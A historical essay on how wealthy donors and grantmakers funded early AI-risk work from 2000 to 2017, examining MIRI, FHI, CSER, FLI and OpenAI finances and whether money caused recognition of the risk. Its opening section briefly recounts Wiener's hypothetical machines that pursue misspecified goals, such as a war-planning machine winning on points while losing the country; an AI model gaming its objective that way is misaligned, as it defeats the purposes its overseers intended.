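# Philanthropic patronage and the recognition of AI risk, 2000 to 2017

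## The patrons, the organisations and the question of cause

AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, especially by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Between 2000 and 2017, a few wealthy donors paid for much of the early work on it. The main ones were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. At the start, people discussed the subject mostly on mailing lists and at futurist gatherings. By the end, Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley had research centres for it, and thousands of people had signed public statements on AI safety. The donors may have caused this change, sped up one already under way, or joined in after others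 had made the concern respectable.

The idea that AI could be dangerous was in print long before the patrons gave any money. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, attacked the popular belief that a machine can only give back what somebody has put into it. Checkers programs that learned from play could already outplay the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours. Wiener also warned that machines act faster than people can follow, so criticism of what a machine is doing may come too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory, set to maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a war-planning machine, trained on a badly scored war game, that wins on points while losing the country. He concluded that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine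 is the purpose which we really desire". Five years later the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect machines far beyond human ability. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

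Recognition also requires that people accept AI risk as a problem worth working on, and there is little sign that either paper achieved this. Good himself did not emphasise the risk, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives a chronology of the idea that starts with an essay of 1863 and has no entry between Good's paper and a 1993 talk by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. From 2000 the entries come every few years. Any chronology compiled in 2015 will be fuller for the recent past, but that is unlikely to fully explain a gap of 28 years.

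### The patrons and what they supported

Patronage is private giving that supports people or organisations working on a subject, together with the contacts and standing that come with it, which are easy to forget and hard to measure. Thiel, for instance, gave money to a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but he also joined its board of advisers in February 2006 and lent his name to the Singularity Summit, the conference it ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Sources disagree about his role in the conference. Pueyo credits Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with starting it, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director. Historians who credit an event to the most famous person involved will tend to overstate what patrons did.

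The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005; it closed in 2024. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 and, in 2014, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which distributed Musk's 2015 gift. Tallinn was therefore both a donor and one of the people doing the work. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

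Timelines Wiki is the fullest source for the Singularity Institute's dates, but it is a secondary source and gives two dates for the change of name to MIRI, 2012 and 30 January 2013. MIRI's own history gives 2013. The table relies on *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey by Belfield, a researcher at CSER, for the conferences of 2015 and 2017.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
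| About 2003 | The institute turns to the dangers of AI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel matches other people's donations to the Singularity Institute |
| May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, match donations to the institute |
| 2012 | Tallinn co-founds CSER |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
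| 2014 | Tallinn and others found FLI |
| 2015 | AI researchers and others meet in Puerto Rico (January); Musk makes his gift; FLI runs a grant competition with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy and selects 37 projects |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to MIRI |
| 2017 | A conference at Asilomar, California, produces a set of AI principles (January); Open Philanthropy makes a larger grant to MIRI |

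Nine years separate Thiel's matching campaign from Musk's gift. A verdict on one of them need not fit the other.

### How the Singularity Institute changed its purpose

The oldest of these organisations, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), was founded to build a machine more intelligent than people, and to do it quickly, rather than to warn about the risks. Its founders were Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the Atkinses, who supplied the first money. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, has explained that they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, which would have given them no reason to wait. Yudkowsky's announcement of April 2001, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, supports this account. It gives the long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the "seed AI", a program able to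 understand and improve itself, which would become the first AI beyond human level.

While looking into how to give such a machine good goals, which he called the Friendly AI problem, Yudkowsky came to think that his earlier assumption about morality was wrong. By Bourgon's account, the institute shifted to the Friendly AI problem around 2003.

The change was less abrupt than this suggests. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already asked whether an artificial mind would be benevolent or hostile, and had described the design a benevolent one would need. The institute also kept its aim of building AI. According to Timelines Wiki, its tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and the 2007 wording still included developing a safe, self-modifying one. Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute much later, describes the founding mission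 more mildly, as helping humanity prepare for machines that exceed human intelligence. That is hard to accept as a description of the early years, given the 2001 announcement.

Yudkowsky changed his mind roughly two years before Thiel's matching campaign, so it is very unlikely that any of the four patrons prompted the change, though the Atkinses' support may well have given him the time to reach it. When Thiel supported the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005, it was still officially a project to build an AI, so gifts to it in those years do not automatically count as support for the recognition of AI risk.

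### Four levels of recognition

AI risk could win acceptance from the press and public, from AI researchers, through dedicated institutions, or from governments. Acceptance can grow at one of these levels without growing at the others, and money may have mattered a great deal at one and hardly at all at another.

Journalists had written about AI risk before any of the four patrons gave money. The Foresight Institute's news page from around the start of 2001 carries an excerpt from a ZDNet article in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, agrees that robots might soon cause human extinction. One such story proves little, because recognition by the press and public requires steady coverage that treats the danger as a real problem rather than a curiosity.

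The evidence for whether AI researchers recognised the risk is in their own conferences, textbooks and research programmes. In 2008 the president of their main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Pueyo reports that the members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though at least one recommended more research on it. Timelines Wiki notes that the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in its edition of December 2009. Belfield reports that the open letter from the later Puerto Rico conference drew over 8,000 signatures, but the letter called for AI to be safe and beneficial, which a person could support without expecting a catastrophe.

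Counting dedicated institutions favours the donors, because a donor who founds a research centre adds to the count. It would therefore be odd to treat CSER as independent evidence that Tallinn's patronage worked. Bodies that universities, companies or other funders set up without the four patrons are better evidence. Belfield lists new groups from late 2014 to 2017, but not all of them were independent of the patrons. The Centre for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for example, opened in 2016 with a large founding grant from Open Philanthropy. The list also includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which are concerned with bias and other present-day harms, so counting every group on it would overstate how widely AI risk was accepted.

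The same difficulty is greater with governments. Belfield credits AI researchers and campaigners with contributing to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and with proposing the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which dates from November 2017. The centre's remit was the social and ethical effects of AI in general, but a government has recognised AI risk only if it addresses the possibility of catastrophe.

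Recognition of AI risk can also pass from researchers to governments. Belfield treats the AI community as an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of experts whose recognised competence gives them influence over policy. If that is right, funding that won over AI researchers could influence governments indirectly, years later, and no financial record would show the connection.

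### Three claims about the money

The strongest claim is that the money created recognition of AI risk, which would otherwise have stayed roughly where Wiener and Good left it. If so, there should be almost no recognition at a given level before the money arrives, and what appears afterwards should start with the people who received the money. The donors should remember finding hardly anybody working on the problem, or having to recruit people to it. Their grants should have drawn in researchers who had not planned to study AI risk, and unsuccessful applicants should mostly have gone back to other subjects.

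If the money *accelerated* recognition, the concern was already spreading and the donors made it spread sooner or faster. In that case, recognition would have risen before the gifts and more steeply after them. We would expect donors to credit the writers and researchers who persuaded them, and to say that lack of funds had held the work back. Grantees would already have had a plan but no salary to pursue it. Unsuccessful applicants would have carried on, but more slowly or on a smaller scale.

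Another possibility is that the money followed recognition of AI risk without causing it. Donors may have read the same books and watched the same progress in AI as everyone else, and given once the concern had become respectable. If so, recognition should have started rising before the money came, with no visible change in its rate of growth when the money arrived. Donors should cite as their reason a book, news event or warning that many other people also knew about. The grants should have paid for work that would have found other funding, so successful and unsuccessful applicants should be doing much the same things a few years later.

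None of these tests is decisive by itself. Visible progress in AI could have moved donors and researchers at the same time, and the money would still have come first, because writing a cheque takes less time than changing a research programme. A real effect is just as easy to miss, since a 2006 gift that helped a few people start work in the subject might show its effects in 2014, when nobody connects the two. Recollections also tend to overstate the influence of gifts, because donors like to have been early and grantees have good reason to call a grant decisive, particularly if they hope for another. Finally, the claims exclude each other only when they concern the same patron at the same level. Thiel's money could have helped to create an institution, while Musk's could have followed press coverage and then accelerated work among researchers.

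### Counterfactuals and additionality

All three claims rest on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a given gift or donor. A grant's additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without it. Suppose a donor spends $300,000 to pay three researchers for a year, and they write six papers on AI risk. Without the grant, one would have found a fellowship elsewhere and written two papers, another would have written one in the evenings, and the third would have worked on something else. The counterfactual is therefore three papers, and the grant's additionality is the other three. Each additional paper cost $100,000, twice the $50,000 found by dividing the grant by all six.

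Now suppose that other people would have written equivalents of the three additional papers anyway, two years later. In the long run, the grant would then have added no papers, but it would have made the work available two years earlier. That is the acceleration claimed for it, and two years could matter a great deal if the danger has to be addressed by a certain time.

The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing only Thiel's 2006 cheque or Thiel himself. If only the cheque is removed, the Singularity Institute still has his name on its board. Removing Thiel also takes away his name and perhaps some of the donors his matching offer attracted, although a number of them would surely have given anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the gift, and the closest comparison is with a group of people who asked for the same money and did not get it.

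## What the financial records show

American charities have to make their tax returns public, so anyone can follow the income and spending of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and of FLI for most of the period. The public part of the return, Form 990, rarely names donors. Their names come from the charities' own lists, grantmakers' announcements, and what staff told people who asked. FHI and CSER belonged to universities and filed no returns of their own, so their funding is much harder to trace.

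Sums are also hard to assign to a single year, because a donor may promise money in one year and pay it over the next three, and the recipient may spend it later still. Most of the larger amounts in this table are promises. These delays matter little before 2015, when the sums were small, but they make a large difference in 2017.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | Unknown, probably small |
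| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000, matching other gifts |
| 2007 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $125,000 |
| About 2010 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $250,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000, matching other gifts |
| 2012 | Tallinn | CSER | Reportedly about $200,000 |
| January 2015 | Musk | FLI | $10 million pledged |
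| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Centre for Human-Compatible AI | About $5.6 million over several years |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 to 2020 | Musk | OpenAI | $38 million to $45 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

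### The Singularity Institute's first decade

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity tax returns, has extracted figures only from 2010 onwards. *SIAI* (2011) is the best guide to earlier years. In it, a reader of Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong examined the returns for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to donate. The writer had expected mostly small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, but found that the institute relied heavily on a few large donors. The writer still decided to donate, so hostility to the institute does not explain the finding.

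It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Because he was an officer, it noted on its returns that no public donations funded the grants. The Atkinses are the most likely source of the money. The sums cannot have been large, since the institute filed the short form meant for small charities from 2002 to 2004 and had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

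At the start of 2006 the institute reported about $95,000 in assets, slightly less than the $100,000 in donations that Thiel offered to match. Other donors gave the full $100,000, so with Thiel's match the campaign raised $200,000. Gifts to the institute rose sharply in 2006 and kept rising, which *SIAI* attributes to new large donors. Officers' pay also jumped in 2006.

Other large donors soon joined Thiel. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These three gifts made up most of the institute's donations that year, and Thiel's share of the total was at most 39 per cent. Few histories of AI risk mention Zahra, who had neither Thiel's fame nor a seat on the advisory board.

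In 2009 the institute discovered that a contractor had stolen $118,803, which was nearly as much as Thiel's gift two years earlier and about 19 per cent of the institute's 2009 gross receipts of $631,794. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute later recovered some of the money through legal action. Using gifts to measure work done requires subtracting such losses.

The clearest statement of Thiel's share comes from Karnofsky (2011), notes of an interview with the institute's staff in February 2011. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and would later run Open Philanthropy, was assessing the institute for donors. The staff told him they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share between 36 and 50 per cent. But they were working from memory, and one of them later wrote to Karnofsky that 2010 income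 would exceed the 2009 figure. The 2010 tax return shows gifts of $756,002 and total revenue of $914,898. If Thiel gave the $250,000 in that calendar year, it was 33 per cent of gifts and 27 per cent of revenue.

The institute depended on Thiel for a quarter to a third of its income, a large share to come from one person. The salaries of its four full-time employees, as reported to Karnofsky, added up to about $226,000, which Thiel's cheque would have covered. This does not prove that the institute would have had no staff without him.

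A lack of money probably did not limit the institute's work in 2010. It ended the year with a surplus of $270,229, and would still have had a surplus of about $20,000 without Thiel's $250,000. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would mean substantially more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a full project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

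The gift still helped the institute by giving it a reserve soon after a theft, and in 2011 spending slightly exceeded income. The accounts record only the money that came in and went out, so they cannot show whether the staff would have stayed at an organisation that one bad month could close, or whether others would have donated if Thiel had not. The case for Thiel's importance is stronger for 2006, because his offer was as large as the institute's entire reserves and there was no surplus of comparable size to fall back on.

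The institute also earned money. It charged for the Singularity Summit from 2008, and its income from services, which then came mainly from the conference, was $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. The 2011 figure was 30 per cent of that year's revenue. The institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a futurist teaching organisation, in December 2012, and its returns for 2012 and 2013 include nearly $700,000 from asset sales. ProPublica's summaries of the returns do not identify the assets, but the Summit is an obvious candidate. If so, an event that Thiel had helped to make respectable earned the institute more than all of his gifts with known dates, which total $475,000.

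### MIRI's donors after 2010

From 2010, MIRI's income and spending can be compared with those of the rest of the field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending by organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It excludes mainstream computer science that might prove useful, such as verifying that software does what its designers intended. The figures for MIRI and FLI come from their tax returns, and those for Open Philanthropy are the sums it awarded for work on AI, regardless of when it paid them.

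| Year | Gifts to MIRI | MIRI's spending | Gifts to FLI | Open Philanthropy's AI awards | Estimated spending of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76m | $0.64m | | | |
| 2011 | $0.66m | $0.96m | | | |
| 2012 | $1.01m | $1.31m | | | |
| 2013 | $1.33m | $0.70m | | | |
| 2014 | $1.24m | $0.95m | $0.20m | | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $1.58m | $1.65m | $2.11m | $1.19m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $2.28m | $1.76m | $3.29m | $6.56m | $6.56m |
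| 2017 | $5.85m | $2.12m | $2.30m | $43.2m | $10.5m (forecast) |

The two figures of $6.56 million for 2016 match by coincidence. One is what a single funder promised, much of it for later years, and the other is what dozens of organisations spent.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447. Comparing these figures with MIRI's income before 2018 would overstate both men's share, because they are lifetime totals and, for recent donors at least, include the matching money that their gifts attracted. An older copy of the list has Tallinn at $1,085,447, so $546,000 of his present total came later. Even the older figure is too high for the period, because MIRI must have compiled that copy some years after 2017. It has Open Philanthropy at $14.8 million, but Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI only $4.25 million by the end of 2017.

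These totals still set an upper limit on the patrons' share. The limit assumes that every dollar credited to the Thiel Foundation, and every dollar in Tallinn's older total, arrived between 2010 and 2016. This certainly overstates Tallinn's giving in those years and almost certainly overstates Thiel's. The limit also includes Open Philanthropy's $500,000 of 2016 and the $250,252 that the older list credits to FLI, as if all of the FLI money had come from Musk and Open Philanthropy. On these assumptions, the patrons gave $3.46 million out of $8.86 million, or 39 per cent. At least 61 per cent of the gifts to MIRI in those seven years must have come from other people, unless one of the patrons was also giving anonymously. Adding 2017, and counting all $3.75 million of Open Philanthropy's second grant in that year, raises the patrons' share to only 49 per cent.

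The records suggest that MIRI had a broad base of donors and was not the creation of a few billionaires. Loren Merritt, a programmer who worked on the x264 video software, gave $750,000, which may well exceed what Tallinn gave in the period. Evans, who joined Tallinn in the matching challenge and later chaired the board, has given $639,196. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors, and the published list of those who gave $5,000 or more includes several people who worked there. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky published chapter by chapter from 2010.

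Small donors were not always reliable, though. In late 2011 a LessWrong post, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), appealed for help with a campaign no larger than the one Thiel had matched six years earlier. Matching offers may also have raised the 61 per cent figure, since some of that money may have been given only because of the Tallinn–Evans challenge.

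Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2017, and people who had grown rich from them became a new kind of donor. *Timeline of AI safety* notes a number of their gifts to MIRI that year, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave at least $500,000. Gifts to MIRI more than doubled in a year, to $5.85 million, but spending rose only from $1.76 million to $2.12 million. At the end of 2017 MIRI had net assets of $7.6 million, enough for more than three years at that rate of spending. Any effects of the 2017 gifts would therefore come mostly after the period this report covers.

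### Oxford, Cambridge and the funders outside the four

FHI also had a wealthy founder's money behind it, but not from Thiel, Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy. It began in 2005 as part of a new school at Oxford that the computing author James Martin had endowed. Its yearly accounts are not separate from the university's, but its spending in 2014 can be roughly estimated. AI Impacts estimated that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work on AI safety that year and spent $1.75 million between them. MIRI's tax return accounts for $0.95 million of that, which leaves about $0.8 million for FHI. So in the last year before Musk's gift, nearly half of the field's spending was at an institute that none of the four patrons had founded.

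Public money also reached FHI. In 2015 the European Research Council, which funds research on behalf of the European Union, awarded Bostrom about €2 million for work on catastrophic risks. Peer reviewers chose the project in a general competition, which is some evidence against the view that the subject depended on patrons. But by then Bostrom had ten years of institutional support and a well-known book, so the award does not show that a beginner with the same ideas could have won public money in 2005.

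Tallinn's first contribution to CSER, at Cambridge, was reportedly about $200,000. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, an old British charity that funds academic research of every kind, awarded £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which people connected with CSER had proposed. The Trust had no particular interest in AI risk, so its decision counts as recognition by an independent body. Tallinn's gift may also have contributed to the award, since CSER gave the applicants a base from which to apply. If so, his $200,000 helped to bring in something like $15 million. But the accounts are equally consistent with the possibility that the Cambridge philosophers and scientists would have won the grant without CSER. The new centre also studied the ethics and social effects of AI generally, so not all of its budget should be counted as funding for work on AI risk.

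In 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2008 panel on the long-term future of AI, gave Stanford money for a study intended to report on AI and its effects for a hundred years. He did not disclose the amount. Because Horvitz was a leading AI researcher, his gift is better evidence that researchers had recognised the subject than that a patron had persuaded them.

Companies were also beginning to pay for safety research. AI Impacts estimated that the safety group at Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. It assumed $300,000 per researcher, which gives a total of $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year, more than FHI had spent in 2014. These numbers are very rough, and AI Impacts warns that they overstate the field's growth. When a researcher moved from a charity to a company, the estimated cost of their work could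 rise about tenfold even if the work did not change.

### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI, more than five times what the whole field had spent the year before. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* makes it very unlikely that he handed over the money that month, though people often write as if he did. FLI received $2.11 million in gifts in 2015, $3.29 million in 2016 and $2.30 million in 2017, or $7.70 million from all donors. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1.19 million of this towards the 2015 grant competition. FLI can therefore have received at most $6.5 million from Musk by the end of 2017, which leaves at least $3.5 million of the pledge unaccounted for.

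There are innocent explanations for the gap. Musk may have paid in stages, as large donors usually do, or sent part of the money to universities through another charity. FLI did not count the whole $10 million as revenue in 2015, as it normally would have if it had treated the pledge as a binding promise. Its total gifts from all donors since the start of 2015 did not pass $10 million until 2018. It is safest to say that Musk pledged $10 million and that, based on FLI's books, up to about two thirds of it could have reached FLI within the period.

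FLI awarded about $7 million to the 37 projects it selected in 2015. It paid no salaries from 2015 to 2017, so most of the $6.37 million it spent in those years probably went to grants and events. AI Impacts estimates that the grantees spent none of their award money in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, they spent about $2.6 million in 2016. The field's total spending rose by $3.28 million that year, so these grants, funded mostly by Musk, could account for roughly four fifths of the increase.

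In 2015, by contrast, estimated spending rose by $1.53 million, of which MIRI's budget accounts for about $0.7 million. Most of the rest came from other work, including the first safety research inside companies. The field was already growing fast, from a very small base, before any money from FLI's grant competition reached a laboratory. A forecaster at the end of 2015 who didn't know about the grants would still have expected growth in 2016, but probably not another doubling.

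Musk gave much more to OpenAI, which he and others founded as a non-profit in December 2015. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that he had given less than $45 million, and Musk's side has put the figure at about $38 million in his lawsuit against the company. Either figure is about four times what he had pledged to FLI, though some of the payments were made between 2018 and 2020.

Whether any of that money belongs in an account of AI risk depends on what one thinks OpenAI was for. Its founders said they wanted to make AI safe and share its benefits widely, but its staff spent most of their time making AI more capable. AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI had 0.5 to 1.5 researchers working on safety at the end of 2016, which would cost $150,000 to $450,000 a year at AI Impacts' standard rate. Counting the full $38 million or $45 million as spending on AI risk would probably overstate it. Still, OpenAI's founders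 talked about the danger in public, which may have contributed to recognition of the risk in ways that a count of safety researchers doesn't measure.

### Open Philanthropy and the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's awards for AI grew about sixfold each year, from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. But one or two large grants made up most of each total, so the totals overstate how sharply its commitment grew. The 2015 figure is its contribution to FLI's competition. In 2016, the founding grant to the Centre for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the grant to MIRI made up about 92 per cent of the total, and Berkeley was to spend its share over several years. In 2017, $30 million, or 69 per cent of the total, went to OpenAI.

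Grants in 2017 total $43.2 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI in one unusual decision. The other $13.2 million is about twice the previous year's total. It includes $3.75 million for MIRI's three-year grant and roughly $9.5 million for everyone else, mostly universities. Even without OpenAI, then, funding grew substantially as the funder widened its support for research.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explains its grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, with no restriction on its use. One year's instalment was nearly as large as AI Impacts' forecast for the entire field in 2017. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from the research it funded.

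Open Philanthropy was also the one to propose these terms. OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. This would have been a strange response if the aim had been to buy safety research, because few people at OpenAI were then doing any.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it could not easily explain its full thinking on the size of the grant, but it gave several reasons. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) arrived within about 20 years. In that case, a leading laboratory like OpenAI would probably have much more influence over events than any group that studied only the risks. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred being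 able to respond to many possible developments over betting on one line of research. It also hoped that a safety programme inside a respected laboratory would make such work more legitimate elsewhere and give leading researchers better careers in it.

Another reason was that OpenAI had enough other income for Open Philanthropy, which usually hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's budget, to be comfortable giving it $30 million. Open Philanthropy added that this was less true of its other grantees in the field. The largest grant therefore went to OpenAI partly because OpenAI could manage without it. That counts against the grant if grants are judged, as they ordinarily are, by whether they fund work that would not otherwise happen, because a well-funded laboratory would probably have done most of the same research anyway. The objection is weaker for a grant meant mainly to give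 Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's decisions.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before it was published. This does not prove that the reasoning was insincere, but it makes the grant a poor guide to what an impartial funder would have paid for the same influence. The grant was the largest single award of the period, but it came after the conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, so it cannot have caused either.

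### Did half a billion dollars build the field?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argued in 2023 that half a billion dollars from effective altruism built the field of AI existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use reasoning and evidence to find where money and careers do the most good. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. Weiss-Blatt's claim has become a common shorthand for the view that donors manufactured the concern.

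Half a billion dollars is far too high for the period up to 2017. AI Impacts' figures for 2014 to 2017 add up to $22.1 million, if its 2017 forecast is taken as accurate. MIRI's tax returns show that it spent $3.6 million from 2010 to 2013. The other estimates for the years before 2014 are generous. If MIRI spent as much in every year from 2001 to 2009 as it took in during 2009, which is much too high for the early years, that adds $5.7 million. If FHI spent $0.8 million on AI in every year from 2005 to 2013, although it worked on many other subjects, that adds $7.2 million. The total is about $39 million, less than a twelfth of half a billion.

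The estimate leaves out some small groups, and AI Impacts calls its 2017 figure a very loose guess. Even if spending in 2017 was twice the forecast, the total would still be under $50 million.

One could defend the larger figure by arguing that pledges matter as well as spending, since people may take up a subject because they expect funding. The next table therefore counts pledges and includes everything Musk gave OpenAI up to 2020. It also adds a $27 million centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced when AI Impacts published its estimate. The centre's exact plans were still unknown at the time. The table counts some money twice, such as Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI.

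| Source of money | Generous estimate |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI awards, 2015 to 2017 | $51 million |
| Musk's gifts to OpenAI | $45 million |
| MIT Media Lab centre | $27 million |
| All gifts to the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2001 to 2017 | $20 million |
| Leverhulme Trust's award to Cambridge | $15 million |
| FHI from 2005 to 2017, at $1 million a year | $13 million |
| Musk's pledge to FLI | $10 million |
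| Total | $181 million |

Even this total is little more than a third of $500 million, and well over a third of it is money for OpenAI. OpenAI has said that it raised more than $90 million from donors other than Musk in its years as a non-profit. Including all of that would bring the total to about $270 million, but most of the money would then be for developing AI rather than for work on its risks.

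Weiss-Blatt's figure of half a billion dollars may still be right for 2023, when the claim was made, but any such total depends heavily on the end year because far more money arrived after 2017 than before. Open Philanthropy's total support for MIRI has grown from $4.25 million in awards by the end of 2017 to $15.9 million today. In 2021 alone, FLI reported receiving $670.5 million in gifts, 87 times what it had received from 2015 to 2017, although it soon recorded large losses when it sold assets.

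By the end of 2017 the field had institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, a technical literature, and safety researchers at leading AI companies. Total spending over the 17 years was perhaps $40 million. Recognition was cheap, although Weiss-Blatt's figure makes it sound expensive. The low cost makes it more plausible that a few donors could have paid for much of it, and also that others could have found the money if those donors had not.

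## Why the patrons gave, in their own words

Before 2015, work on AI risk cost so little that thousands of rich people could have funded it, but hardly any did. The four patrons differed from the rest mainly in having been persuaded of the danger. If a donor believed in the danger before giving, the money cannot have caused that belief, though it may have helped spread it to other people.

The evidence is uneven. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, argued about AI risk in public for five years before he backed a grant for it. Tallinn left a long email exchange from a few months after his first known gift. Musk made a few public remarks, and much of what Thiel has said about his early gifts came almost two decades after he made them.

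| Donor | Who or what persuaded them | Interested by | First known gift for this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Yudkowsky, in person | 2005, perhaps more in hope than in worry | December 2005 |
| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's essays | 2009 | December 2010 |
| Musk | Unclear at first; later Bostrom's book | June 2014 at the latest | January 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | Talks with AI researchers, the reception of Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference | Early 2015 | 2015 |

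### Thiel and the friendly machine

Thiel reportedly met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute event in 2005. The Singularity Institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, according to Timelines Wiki, which made it easier for Yudkowsky to meet rich people who liked futurism. Thiel made his first matching offer that December.

It is harder to establish what Thiel thought his money was for. During 2005 the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and to groups interested in life extension, so an attentive supporter would have known that it considered AI dangerous, even though it was still officially trying to build one. The plainest public statement of what Thiel's money was for is a May 2007 appeal. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) describes a $400,000 matching challenge, backed by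 Thiel, for a long-term programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". The institute released a video with the appeal, featuring three people not known for wanting technology to slow down, the AI entrepreneur Barney Pell, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute.

Taken literally, the appeal was to build a safe AI, and Thiel probably understood it that way. A donor in 2007 could support both safety and building, because the institute planned to prevent a dangerous AI by building a safe one first. Karnofsky, who met its staff and supporters from 2007 onwards, remembers that the staff thought they might build a general AI themselves, well before anyone else.

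Thiel has since turned against the people he paid. In talks since 2023 he has said that the circle around the institute in the 2000s were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, and that they meant to build the AI. Around 2015 he came to think they had become Luddites. In lectures on the Antichrist in autumn 2025, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the kind of people who would stop all science. He returned to the theme in February 2026, again citing Thunberg.

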